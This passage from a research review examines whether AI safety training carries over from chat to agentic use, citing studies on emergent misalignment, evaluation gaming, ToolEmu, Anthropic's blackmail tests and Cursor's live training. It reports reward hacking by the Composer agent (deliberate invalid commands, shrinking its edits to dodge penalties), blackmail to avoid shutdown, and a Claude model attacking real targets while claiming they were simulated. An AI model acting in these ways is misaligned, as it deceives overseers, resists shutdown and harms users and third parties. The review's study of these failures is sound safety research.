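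Dubiński and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in a simpler setting. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when they asked for the answer in the form of code. When they trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate with the code-like prompt was only 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. These tests used single answers, so they show that chat tests can miss misalignment, but they don't show what happens when a model acts.

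*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by giving models the same prompts and rules with and without tools. Some models that followed the rules when they could only respond in text broke them when they had tools.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) provide further evidence in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. The training used documents about the rules, example answers, and rewards from another model that judged whether answers complied. Afterwards, the model cheated less on short writing tasks whose prompts revealed an exploitable scoring method, but about as often as before on multi-step coding tasks that could only be solved by cheating. In a separate test of harmful actions by agents, two of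 the three versions they trained did somewhat worse than the original model.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded cheating in a set of coding environments. The rule-trained models learned to cheat on new coding tasks as well, but still cheated less than the original model on the writing tasks. The safety training came before the cheating in this study and after it in Anthropic's, so this is not a replication. In both studies, however, safety training worked better in text-only tests than in agentic ones.

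### Adding agentic situations to safety training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained models on the kind of situation an agent meets. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which one language model imitates the tools and another grades the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most requests are legitimate but risky. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose.

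All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, mostly because they acted before gathering enough information. One guessed a dose of 1,500 milligrams and entered it in a patient's record. After safety training, the same model asked what the dose should be.

The training used pairs of recorded runs on the same task and made the safer run in each pair more likely relative to the other. The runs came from 27 different models, so this was open-loop training. The training matched the type of situation in deployment but not the particular states that each trained model would reach. It still made the models much safer on 72 tasks they had not trained on.

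Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness to see whether the improvement would last, and measured

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If S_safe were 2.5 and S_help were 1.5, an S_both of 2.34 would give a persistence of 0.84. Plaut found an average persistence of 0.84, meaning that 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training.

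Gains in safety brought roughly proportional losses in helpfulness, even when Plaut trained for both at once. The recordings included runs that were both safe and helpful, so the models could in principle have learned to be both. Plaut trained only four fairly small models and tested them with the same kind of simulated tools as in training.

Training on an agent's own failures would be closer to DAgger. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one such method, FATE, which turns an agent's failed runs into examples of how to repair them, then selects among those examples for both safety and usefulness.

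Anthropic's experience suggests that training in deployment conditions is not enough, and may not always be necessary. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. They now think the gap between this training and agentic use is largely why the models sometimes misbehaved in fictional agentic tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

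Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, similar to the test scenarios, in which the model had a chance to misbehave but did not. This reduced its average rate of misalignment on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

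The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. In these conversations, the model uses no tools and has no decision of its own to make. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

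This is the clearest evidence here against the idea that safety training has to resemble deployment. But the result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19%. The advice and the agentic scenarios differed in both the situation and how Claude produced the answers, so better answers may explain much of the advantage.

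Making the training data more like deployment had some effect. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations made behaviour in the agentic tests improve slightly faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

Training on scenarios close to a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios close to a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports serious failures by leading models from several companies in other simulated deployments.

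### Customers who are too cooperative

Many agents work with people, and developers often use a language model to play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic these simulated users are. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same customer-service agent.

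The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were usually more polite, gave all the details at once and rarely complained. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and describing real customers' behavior in the prompt made one model less realistic overall.

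The automatic score also often differed from the human customers' judgments. The customers considered 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent trained on this score would often get the wrong feedback, even with human customers.

Developers can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error changes with the difficulty of the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They also exposed different failures from those that occurred with people, and the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model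 played the user.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found large differences. Combining simulators that behave differently came closer to real users than using either alone, so it is a partial remedy, and it resembles domain randomisation.

These comparisons measure behaviour, user ratings and task success, but not how often an agent would harm a real customer or how much worse an agent becomes from training with simulated customers.

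There is less evidence on simulated tools. Plaut's scores changed little when a different model imitated the tools, but this doesn't show that real tools would give similar scores. In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes a code editor, says that training environments must closely imitate a user's computer, partly because the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake. Mistaking a real environment for a simulated one is more dangerous. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated.

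### Learning from people who use the product

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on live use. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the agent first learned in large collections of code, using the actual product's search and editing tools. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not, so they also train on rewards derived from users' reactions.

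The company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on benchmarks. Releasing this often keeps the training data closer to the current policy than ordinary deployment logs are.

In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues did not compare live training with an equal amount of extra training in simulation, so the test does not show how much of the improvement required real users.

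Live training also taught Composer to exploit flaws in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent wrote an invalid command. Composer learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately writing one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. In Plaut's medical example, asking a question was the safe choice. Cursor's reward could not distinguish sensible caution from avoiding work, and the agent made fewer and fewer edits until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

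Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use, because users who need working code will react badly. But in both cases the environment and the users were already real, and the fault was in how Cursor calculated the reward, so a closer match to deployment would not have fixed it. Jackson and colleagues also report no figures on harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files, so their results don't show whether live training made Composer safer.
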